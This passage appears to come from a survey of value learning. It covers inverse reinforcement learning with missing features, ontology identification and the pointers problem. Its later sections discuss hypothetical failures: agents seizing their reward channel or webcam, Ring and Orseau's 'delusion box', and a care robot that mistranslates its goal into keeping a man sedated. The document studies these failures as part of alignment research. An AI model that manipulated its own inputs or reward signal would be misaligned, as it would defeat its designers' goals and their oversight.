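In Bobu and colleagues' remedy, the robot infers both the weights and β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann rule, which designers usually fix in advance. If some set of weights explains what the person did, she looks fairly rational under those weights and β is high. If she looks almost random under every set of weights, the feature list probably lacks something she cares about. The robot can therefore flag a possible missing feature when the most probable β is below some threshold for every candidate θ. The candidates must all have the same overall size for their β values to be comparable, because doubling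 every weight and halving β predicts the same behaviour.

For a single push, the robot needs a faster estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ sets how much she minds the effort. Suppose the woman pushes with a strength of 10, mostly sideways, when a push of 3 in the right direction would have changed height and length just as much. The squares of these strengths differ by 91. Someone who wanted the cup lower might push down with a strength of 3.5, which gives a difference of 3.25 and a β̂ 28 times as high. When a hard push changes the listed features only a little, the person was probably trying to do something else.

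To decide how much to learn from a push, the robot needs a reference for which values of β̂ are normal. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and used them to estimate the probability that a listed feature explains a given push. The robot scales its update by this probability. If it were 0.1 for the push away from the laptop, the height weight would move by 0.03 instead of 0.3.

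They tested this with 12 participants and measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the ideal path. When participants corrected something the robot had no feature for, the gap was significantly smaller with the new method than with the standard rule (p = 0.001). When the robot did have a feature for what they corrected, the two methods did equally well. The new method kept the robot from learning something false, but the robot still didn't learn what people wanted, so they would have to correct it again next time.

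The method can miss a gap when one of the robot's features happens to correlate with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, β was correctly low for every candidate. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

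A low β can also be a false alarm. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature favoured going straight down and staying there, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. It needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right weights clearly. A false belief could also produce a low β, and β alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

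Ben's year of refusing milk would never trigger the alarm, because the feature "contains milk" predicts every refusal and makes him look perfectly rational. Longer lists of features make such gaps harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive set of candidates can explain more of what people do, including things they did for other reasons, and that only much more data would reveal the gap.

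*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for gaps differently, by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If every path keeps the same distance from the laptop, that distance probably matters. If the cup's height varies widely, the person may not care about it, or the demonstrations may not have covered it properly. The robot explains in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This method recovered the reward function significantly better than asking at random. But a robot can measure how much a feature varies only if it can already compute that feature, so the method helps when weights are poorly known but not when features are missing.

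### Building features from simpler ones

Early work built new features from simple ones. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 method by Sergey Levine and colleagues that joins simple features with "and". From "the cup is above the laptop" and "the cup is full", it could build "a full cup is above the laptop". The combined feature helps because a weighted sum of the two simple features can't penalise the combination without also penalising at least one of them alone. The method performs well in problems with discrete states. However, a designer still has to supply the simple features, and the method can't build a feature that involves the laptop if none of the simple ones does.

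Choi and Kim (2013) infer the features and the weights together. They use a prior called the Indian buffet process, which doesn't fix the number of features in advance, so they can infer from the data how many are in use. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) classes this approach as feature selection rather than feature learning, because it assumes that the features are already known and only chooses among them.

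Another option is to drop the list and train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the raw state. But the same demonstrations must then determine both which features matter and how much each one matters. Bobu and colleagues point out that a network trained on one path around the laptop might learn to reward upright cups or curved paths. Ruling out such alternatives takes many varied demonstrations.

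### Teaching a feature by hand

Bobu and colleagues propose asking the person to teach the missing feature separately. When a push yields a low β̂, the robot asks for "feature traces", in which the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. The woman would start with the cup directly above her laptop and move it away until she was comfortable with the distance, then do the same in other directions and from other heights.

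The person teaching the robot doesn't have to assign any numbers. The robot assumes that the feature never increases along a trace, so any two points on a trace can serve as a comparison, with the earlier point counted as the higher one. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule, as in RLHF, except that the rule compares feature values instead of rewards. The training also pushes all the starting points towards one high value and all the end points towards one low value. A trace with 31 points yields 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces yield 4,650, so a few minutes of teaching can produce a lot of data.

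The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it couldn't explain. Suppose that push reduced closeness to the laptop by 8. Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most, so the laptop weight becomes 0.05 × (−8) = −0.4 and the height weight stays at 0. The push now has the effect the woman intended. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, argues that it is fair to ask her because she has just made the correction and knows what she meant by it.

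An expert could teach a real robot arm simple features, such as closeness to a laptop, with only four traces. Bobu and colleagues then left out one feature that mattered and compared their method with a deep network trained on demonstrations. Their method's reward function was closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried, even though they gave the network more data points.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method also taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. When only one feature was missing, the resulting reward functions still beat the deep network, even though the network had learned from an expert using the real arm. When novices had to teach the robot all of its features, the reward functions had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues think this may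 be partly because it is hard to show distances in three dimensions with a mouse.

They acknowledge a bigger gap in the evidence. They told participants which features to teach, so they did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly. A person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop probably knows why. Ben may know only that milky coffee makes him feel unwell, and someone who wants a robot to move "comfortably" may have no idea how to demonstrate comfort.

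### Asking a language model

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to find the missing feature, so the person doesn't have to teach it. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward function.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives this path and the person's demonstration, both written out state by state, along with a description of the task and the surroundings. It names the feature most likely to explain the difference.
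3. The language model writes code that computes this feature from the state.
4. Maximum-entropy IRL fits weights to the longer list of features. If the robot's new path is still too far from the demonstration, the process starts again.

In a simulated version of the cup-and-laptop task, Peng and colleagues moved the goal and tested the learned reward function on the new layout. On a scale where the best possible path scores 1, the robot's path scored 0.90. The new features have names and readable code, so a person could check them much more easily than features inside a neural network.

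However, ALGAE decided whether to stop in the simulation by comparing the two paths using the true features, which a robot learning from a real person wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues say that ideally the user would judge whether the robot was behaving as desired. Their result therefore shows that a language model can suggest useful features, but not that the method can detect without help when its list is complete.

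*ELEMENTAL* (2024) divides the work similarly. A vision-language model proposes features from a visual demonstration, and a procedure sets their weights to match the demonstration.

Language models are useful here because the text they are trained on includes many common reasons for people's preferences, such as why coffee shouldn't go near a laptop. They will probably be less useful when someone's reason is unusual. If a woman steers the cup away from an old notebook because it belonged to her father, a language model may well produce the explanation that she wants to keep paper dry. A robot using that explanation would protect the notebook, but it would also protect paper she doesn't care about, such as junk mail.

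### Learning what a named value means

"Sustainability" is harder to write code for than distance from a laptop. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn a "grounding" for each named value, a function that measures how well something satisfies that value in a particular setting. They then learn how much each person cares about each value.

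In one example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the highway. The city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city centre at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, so they take the highway even though it is slower and they care more about efficiency.

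Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the groundings from expert comparisons rather than ordinary demonstrations, because a demonstration shows only what someone considers best. If a person always chooses a over b and c, we don't learn which of b and c they prefer. Experts compare two routes with respect to a single value and rate how much better one is on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating follows the Bradley–Terry rule, with each route's score for that value in place of its total reward. For sustainability, the city centre compared with the highway would get 0.31. For each value, a neural network learns a reward function that reproduces these ratings. Maximum-entropy IRL then infers each person's weights from their behaviour.

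Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. One was a fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 states and two values. The values were professionalism and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. After 10,000 comparisons, the learned groundings ranked more than 98 per cent of test pairs correctly. The inferred weights were almost exactly right, but for this step the researchers gave the algorithm the simulated firefighters' complete policies, which is equivalent to unlimited demonstrations.

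In the other simulation, drivers chose routes on a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments. The learned groundings for sustainability, comfort and efficiency ranked every test pair correctly. This was an easy test, because the network's only inputs were fuel use, a comfort cost and travel time, and the researchers had defined the three values as exactly those quantities. The network only had to learn which input to use for each value.

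The drivers' weights were harder to recover. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights led to nearly the same routes. The routes might differ if the driver switched to an electric car, which uses less energy at low speeds. The learner could then recommend a slower road to save energy, even though the driver doesn't care about saving it.

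The method learns more of a value's meaning from data than ordinary IRL does, but its designers still supply the features, the transition function and the names of the values. It also assumes that everyone in a society shares one grounding for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society, and that a fixed dataset becomes outdated as values change.

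### The same states underneath

These methods partly relax Sense 3 of the fixed world model, the fixed vocabulary. The list of features can grow, but the list of states stays the same. A feature is a function of the state, whether it comes from a designer, a language model or a person guiding a robot arm. If the same state represents two situations, every feature has the same value for both, and so does any reward function built from those features.

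In the experiments with feature traces, the state consisted of the positions of the robot's joints and the surrounding objects, and the orientation of its hand. The robot can use these numbers to compute how close the cup is to the laptop, but not whether the cup is full. If the woman minds only full cups, the robot will keep steering empty ones around her laptop too, however many traces it gets. A language model might correctly guess that fullness is the missing feature, but it couldn't write code to compute it from a state that doesn't record it.

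How serious this is depends on how much the state contains. A camera image could show whether a cup is full, and Ben's robot could read "lactose-free" on a carton. But richer inputs also contain more accidental patterns. Bobu and colleagues used only a short list of coordinates. Even so, they found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together because of spurious correlations, and they reported results using only one or the other.

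Some things people care about, such as the safety of the friend in hiding in Soares's example, don't appear in any image. To represent that safety, a learner would need a latent variable, which is a quantity in its world model that it infers and never directly observes, and a model of how its actions affect that variable. None of these methods adds a latent variable about the world or changes the transition function. The robot that has learned to keep coffee away from the laptop still doesn't represent spills. If its only new feature is how close its hand is to the laptop, it will take the same detour when carrying a paperback.

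## Translating learned values into a new world model

When a robot adds a feature, such as closeness to a laptop, its states stay the same, so the weights it has already learned still apply. Replacing the states is more disruptive because a reward function takes a state as its input. If the learner adopts a world model with different states, it can't evaluate the reward function it has learned until it finds the things in the new model that the function was about. Researchers call this problem ontology identification.

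### Diamonds without atoms

In the standard example, which Soares describes, programmers train a system to make diamond. They think of the world in terms of atoms, and label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. To use these labels, the system has to locate atoms in each outcome, so the programmers look inside its world model and hard-code a tool that picks them out. Later the system develops a better theory, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool looks for carbon atoms among the basic objects, finds none, and counts zero diamonds in every outcome.

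Soares points out that the system would keep acting, guided by whatever small probability it still gave to a world with basic carbon atoms. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that it gives the new physics a probability of 0.999 and the hypothesis that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere out of sight a probability of 0.001. It can run a diamond press, or it can search for the hidden atoms, which would yield 1,000 diamonds if they exist. The press makes real diamonds out of protons, neutrons and electrons, but the tool counts none of them, so running the press is worth 0. The search is worth 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the system abandons the press. More evidence for the new physics doesn't help, because even at odds of one in a billion the search is worth more than 0.

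A chemist would say that a carbon atom was always a six-proton nucleus and its electrons. Ideally the system would work this out too, but Soares knows of no way to make it do so reliably.

The problem can also arise without new physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website about AI alignment, separates two things that programmers may not know: what diamonds are ultimately made of, and how the learner's model represents them. A practical learner would represent wings when it worked on aerodynamics and atoms when it worked on chemistry, instead of modelling a whole aeroplane atom by atom. It might well find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about physics, and that change alone could break the programmers' tool.

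IRL ties a goal to a particular world model even though nobody writes the goal by hand. The weight that Ben's robot learned for "contains milk" is tied to the robot's states, just as the diamond counter is tied to atoms. A reader of the Arbital page objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define, the reader argues, that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, which nobody would try with a realistic goal. That criticism is fair only for hand-written goals.

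### A map from new states to old ones

The goal of a system like Soares's refers to a model that the system no longer uses. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and proposes translating each state of the new model into the old one and scoring the translation.

De Blanc works with finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models can have different states, but they must share actions and observations, which de Blanc treats as fixed by the agent's body.

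The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. (De Blanc's φ has nothing to do with the features φ₁ to φₙ in a reward function.) It is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If U is the utility function on the old states, the utility of a new state s is

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × U(old state)

A new state is therefore worth 0.7 if it has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state worth 1 and a 0.3 probability of corresponding to one worth 0.

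The translation depends on finding a good φ. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should match them nearly exactly. He argues that this aim is sensible because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

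To measure the match, he borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science: two models match if each can be used to simulate the other. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. To predict the effect of action x in the new model by way of the old one, the agent does the following:

1. It translates the new state into old states with φ.
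2. It applies the old model's table for the action, T₀ˣ.
3. It translates the result back with φ⁻¹.

If the maps are good, the answer will be close to what the new model's own table, T₁ˣ, predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and each model should also predict the other's observations.

De Blanc measures closeness by KL divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q), and for two tables he adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

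Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula puts both maps around each observation table, but tables of those sizes can't be multiplied together. The two observation terms here follow his description in words.)

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

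He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck at several different answers. The best map from ten runs was:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
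| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the new middle place resembles the two old inner places about equally. Only new place 5 corresponds to old place 4, so the translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

De Blanc observes that the two maps nearly undo each other, so translating there and back loses little information. The loss is smaller at the ends than in the middle. If the agent translates new place 3 into the old model and back, it gets place 3 with probability only 0.276 and is more likely to get place 2 or place 4.

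A goal about the middle would also be harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at old place 3, which was one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the new corridor, those are two different places. The map gives a utility of 1 to new place 4 and 0.496 to new place 3, so the agent would stand at new place 4, one step from the right end. That is reasonable, but it would be wrong if the agent's designer had put a charging socket two steps from the left end.

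### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the discussion. It applies only to finite-state models and isn't computationally tractable for large ones. The two maps contain 40 numbers in total in the corridor example, but would contain two trillion for two models with a million states each. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when states vary continuously. He also doubts whether uncertainty about which model is right should be kept separate from uncertainty about the state within a model. One could instead give the agent a single large model, specify utilities for some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

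He expects that, in practice, programmers would list a family of possible models and translate the utility function into each one before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility function for every model in the family, but its programmers would have to anticipate the kind of model it might discover.

The method also needs models whose states can be listed. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. Each explanation is an arbitrary program that predicts what the agent will observe next. A successful program may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. De Blanc's method would be similarly hard to apply to a large neural network, because the network doesn't come with a table of states.

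Even with small, fully readable models, the best structural match can be the wrong translation. Suppose a care robot has the goal that an old man is well. In its model he is either "well" or "in pain", and a pill makes him well. He lies quietly when he is well and calls out when he is in pain. The robot then learns that the pills are sedatives. The man was never in pain, and he calls out because he wants somebody to talk to. The robot's new model also has two states, "sedated" and "awake", with the same observations as before, so the best structural match translates "well" as "sedated".

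If "sedated" is matched with "well" and "awake" with "in pain", the two models now have the same table for each action, and de Blanc's sum is zero, its lowest possible value. The opposite match is closer to what anyone who cared about the man would choose, but it makes the sum infinite because it predicts that a man who has had a pill will call out. So the robot translates its goal into keeping him sedated and goes on giving him pills.

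More detailed models would make this error less likely, because a man who is well also eats, goes for walks and phones his daughter, and a sedated man does none of these things. But the example shows a weakness in de Blanc's reason for relying on structure. An agent changes its model because the old one was wrong about something. If the old model was wrong about the thing the goal refers to, the part of the new model that most resembles the old description may represent something else.

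Structure can also fail to determine which states match. Suppose a sealed letter contains either good or bad news, and the agent never opens it. Swapping the two states leaves every table unchanged, so both matches are equally good, and the one the agent ends up with would depend on where the hill-climbing starts.

### Easier and harder translations

How hard it is to translate values depends on how the two models are related. In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems that need different solutions. Many of them involve a change of granularity, where the new model describes the same thing in more or less detail. Among these, Pärnpuu distinguishes simple reduction, multiple realizability and incommensurability, from easiest to hardest.

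In a simple reduction, a bridge law connects a category in one model to a category in the other. "A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons" would be a bridge law for Soares's system. Pärnpuu counts the molecular theory of heat as another simple case, but thinks moving from a sub-atomic model of physics to a quantum one would probably take a wider understanding of how quantum effects work. De Blanc's opening example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

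Multiple realizability means that one category at one level corresponds to several at another. For example, pain may involve different physical states in a human and in a chimpanzee. De Blanc's map can represent this easily, since any number of new states can map to the same old one, but finding all of those new states is hard. A learner that had identified pain with one pattern of activity in human nerves might overlook it in an animal whose nervous system works differently.

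Philosophers of science call two theories incommensurable when the concepts of one can't be defined in terms of the other. The old and new world models may likewise have no bridge law linking their concepts, and whether a correct translation exists depends on what the original values referred to. De Blanc's method would return a translation even if no correct one exists. The probabilities for each new state must sum to one, so a state that resembles nothing in the old model still gets matched with something.

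Pärnpuu treats changes of context as a separate group. A pointing finger is harmless in some cultures and very insulting in others. A learner that moves between two such cultures may describe the gesture in the same detail as before, so it has no new states to translate, but the value it learned in the first culture is wrong in the second.

### Translating a person's values into the learner's terms

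Jessica Taylor's account of value learning uses a map like de Blanc's, but from the learner's ontology to a person's. She supposes that the learner has inferred how the person conceives of the world, along with a utility function U_H over histories described in those terms. She considers three ways it could then make plans. It could imitate the person. It could search for the plan that looks best according to the person's own model. Or it could predict what each plan would lead to using its own model, translate the predicted history ω into the person's terms, and score it:

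U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

where E is the average over the possible translations.

A learner that plans with the person's own model doesn't need a map between that model and its own, but it repeats the person's mistakes. For the man who takes antibiotics for his colds, it would plan to get more antibiotics. A learner that makes its own predictions and then translates them into terms the person would recognise can do better. It predicts that the virus will run its course and that the pills will upset his stomach, translates this as "still ill, and now with stomach ache", and gives the plan a low score.

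Taylor is pessimistic about the approach because, she argues, the map would have to be very powerful and reliable. She gives the example of autonomy, one of the abstract things people value. If the learner manipulates someone into agreeing with it, the map has to translate that history into one in which the person has little autonomy, even if the learner's own model represents it only as a sequence of messages and replies. The data also don't fully determine the person's ontology, and any uncertainty about how to map it becomes uncertainty about what the person values.

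Planning makes the requirement even stricter, because a planner picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose the learner compares a million plans, and the map scores nearly all of them correctly but gives an excellent score to a bad plan about once in every 100,000. That leaves about ten bad plans with excellent scores. Unless many plans really are excellent, the learner will probably choose a bad one. De Blanc's corridor has only five places to choose from, so a map's success there is no evidence that it would work in a search this large.

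### Describing the goal and looking for a match

A designer could describe what the goal is about and have the learner look for whatever fits the description in its current model, instead of translating old states. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes this for agents that have to learn their world models. The designer can't write a utility function over states the agent hasn't learned yet, but usually knows something about what the environment contains. A description might include text, images or sounds. In one of Hibbard's examples, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

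Hibbard works through a much smaller case. The environment has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. At every step they change as follows:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value;
- r takes the previous value of s;
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent observes only s and v. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. Its initial model has no such variable.

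The agent can infer a third variable from its observations, which usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so if s and v were the whole environment, the cycle could have at most four steps. Hibbard argues that with enough data the agent will almost certainly learn the correct rules. The description then fits exactly one variable in the model, r, and the agent can start working out r's value and matching it.

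Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match nothing in the agent's model, or several things, and that what it matches may change as the agent learns. If the agent in his example discovered another variable that its sensors don't show, "the variable that is not observed" would match both variables. Hibbard assumes that the agent has an algorithm for matching descriptions to models but doesn't say how it would work. For real goals, that algorithm would have to solve most of the hard parts of ontology identification.

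Arbital suggests that a program could look for carbon in an unfamiliar model by searching for things that are made of three kinds of smaller things, six of each, and joined in a tetrahedral pattern to four others of the same kind. The program could repeat the search every time its model changed. But the designer has to guess how the new model will represent carbon, and small errors matter. This search would miss the roughly 1 per cent of natural carbon atoms that have seven neutrons instead of six.

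A good description can contain information that the old model's structure lacks. If the care robot had been told that well people eat, walk and talk to their families, it would have had a reason to reject "sedated" as a match for "well". But somebody has to supply the description, because a reward function inferred by IRL consists of weights on states or features and contains no description of what the person had in mind.

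### Finding the person again

A learner that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask the people it works for, or it could infer their values again from their behavior as described by the new model. Either way, it has to know which parts of the new model represent those people.

Soares describes a system in which programmers mark one part of the world model as the operator and write rules for extracting preferences from that part. The system may at first model the operator as a simple reward function. As it learns, it comes to model the operator as a fuzzy, changing region of the world, built out of cells, which consist of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. The mark has to keep picking out the operator through these changes. Arbital notes that asking the programmers therefore leaves the same problem, because the system still has to identify the programmers. If its definition says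 that programmers are made of carbon atoms, it may fail to find them once it models the world as quantum fields.

Standard IRL hides this difficulty because the learner receives a finished record of states and actions and doesn't have to find the person. A learner with a physical model of the person would have to decide which events count as the person's actions, as in the case of the pilot who hits back by reflex. If the learner revises its model and then counts different events as actions, it will have a different record of behaviour and may infer different values, even though the person has done nothing new.

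A reader on the Arbital page replies that whatever process first taught the system what a programmer is should also work under a new physical theory. Learning that people consist of quantum fields doesn't stop anyone from recognising a colleague. This seems right for a system that learned to recognise people by their faces, voices and habits, since new physics doesn't change these. The reply doesn't help with a system whose programmers attached a fixed label to one part of its original model. Recognising people through a particular camera or microphone also ties the system's idea of a person to its inputs, so it could lose track of its operator when someone replaced the camera, or mistake a good recording for the operator.

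### Goals about inputs

De Blanc considers avoiding ontological crises by defining the goal in terms of percepts, the inputs the agent receives. The set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, for example, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, so it can switch from a model based on atoms to one based on quantum fields without translating its goal.

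De Blanc rejects this because an agent's designers care about its effects on the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. In Arbital's example, an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds could take control of its own webcam and feed it pictures. Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent agent with a reward channel to behave as intended only until it can gain decisive control of the channel.

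Hibbard reports Ring and Orseau's more formal version of the objection. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1, and an agent averages 0.9 without using the box. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that it has found such a box, its expected reward is at least 0.95 if it uses the box and at most 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905 if it doesn't. The second figure assumes that the agent would get the full reward if the box turned out not to exist. The advantage of using the box grows as the agent explores and becomes surer that the box exists.

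Hibbard's own agent has access to a delusion box too, since it can set what its sensors show. But its utility depends on r, which it never sees directly, and it needs accurate observations of s and v to infer r. Using the box would make its guesses worse, so it doesn't. Hibbard shows this only for simple examples, and notes that in a fully predictable environment the agent would have no reason to keep observing once it had learned the rules. Still, the example is a good reason not to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, instead of the world, just to avoid translating it.

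De Blanc's method relies on percepts, though not as the goal. Its observation tables help determine which new state matches which old one, and they contributed to the care robot's wrong match.

### A prior that never leaves its ontology

Another way to avoid translation is to keep the agent's ontology fixed. A Bayesian agent only shifts probability among the hypotheses in its prior. If every hypothesis is written in the same ontology as the utility function, then every outcome the agent can consider has a utility, whatever it observes, and no ontological crisis can occur.

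Arbital examines this idea with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. It works like AIXI, but its only hypotheses are simulated universes made of classical atoms. Its goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, which it measures in any future it considers by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the agent observes the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that the world is made of quantum fields, because none of its hypotheses describe such a world directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits is that an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows. AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what it would do.

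AIXI-atomic fails because its goal no longer concerns the diamonds its designers wanted. De Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, but AIXI-atomic can still make good predictions, because a world of atoms can contain a computer that simulates other kinds of physics. According to Arbital, giving no probability to universes made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as giving them probability but treating every outcome in them as equally good. So, as with Soares's system, only hypotheses with basic carbon atoms influence what AIXI-atomic does.

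A less strict version would let the agent build any model to make predictions but require it to assign value only in its original terms. That agent could use quantum physics to predict what a diamond press will do. But to score the result, it would need a map like φ to determine how much diamond there is in an outcome described by quantum physics.

Keeping one ontology works better when it describes everyday objects. A household robot whose hypotheses all concern cups, laptops and people can ignore a new theory of physics, because none of its states are defined in terms of atoms. But it can only make the distinctions its designers gave it. If Ben drinks lactose-free milk but still refuses ordinary milk, a robot that records only whether a drink contains milk has to treat some of his choices as mistakes, however consistent they are.

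## What human values refer to when human concepts are mistaken

People state some of their values using mistaken concepts, and a learner that translates those values into its own terms may have nothing in its model that matches the concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the pointers problem. People's concepts feel to them like pointers to real things, and the learner has to work out which things, if any, they point to.

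### Values over things nobody observes

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts with an idealised person who reasons perfectly, so none of the difficulty comes from bias or carelessness. She has a world model M and picks the action a with the highest

E_M[U(Z) | a]

where U is her utility function, Z stands for the things she cares about, and E_M is the average over what M predicts will follow from a.

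Nearly everything in Z is a latent variable. A person's eyes receive only light, and from it she infers trees, cars and other people's moods. Even with unlimited time to think, she couldn't work out all these variables, because no video of a tree shows the position of every atom in it.

Like the operator in Soares's example, whose friend is in hiding, she cares about the true values of these variables, which she may never learn, and not about her estimates of them. In Wentworth's example, a learner shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. She doesn't notice it in the pictures, so she ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. When she does see mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, she ranks that world low. A learner that doesn't distinguish what she cares about from what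 she believes may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

The learner could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. She would certainly object to "hide the genocide from the press". But this works only if she can predict each action's consequences and her world model can represent the action. A premodern thinker's world model, for example, might have included no concept of genetic engineering.

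She can also care about people she has never thought about. Suppose her utility is U₁(Z₁) + U₂(Z₂) + U₃(Z₃) and her action affects only Z₃. She can choose well by comparing values of the third term, without working out the other two. The learner then can't infer anything about those two from her choice, even if it knows exactly what she believes and how she plans. So it can't learn from her behaviour how much she values the happiness of strangers she will never affect.

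Finally, some of the variables in Z may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts, not just her belief that they are happy. What should a learner do for her if there are no ghosts?

### Wentworth's dilemma

The learner has a better model, N, and needs to score a plan for this person. If it uses her model, every term in E_M[U(Z) | a] is defined, but the predictions are only as good as hers. The learner will keep buying incense for the ghosts, just as it would keep buying antibiotics for the man with a cold. If it uses N, the predictions improve, but N may contain no variable for ghosts, in which case U has no input.

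A correct map like de Blanc's would supply the missing input, if one existed. The pointers problem is to determine which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some cases are easy. Trees are a repeated pattern, and examining one helps predict the next, so even an observer with a very different model could notice the pattern. Other concepts, such as a perpetual motion machine, probably correspond to nothing.

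Many concepts fall in between. Suppose the man with the cold wants his body free of germs. The learner could translate "germs" as the bacteria and viruses in its model, but that would include the gut bacteria that help him digest his food. If he has never heard of those, his concept doesn't determine whether they count as germs.

Steinhardt argues that a person's value function is a latent variable in the learner's model, so the learner may infer it wrongly if that model is misspecified. Wentworth responds that mistaken human concepts are a worse problem. Designers can try to improve the learner's model, but the inputs to the value function are latent variables in the person's model, which designers can't choose. If the person's model fits the world badly, a perfect model of the world won't contain those variables.

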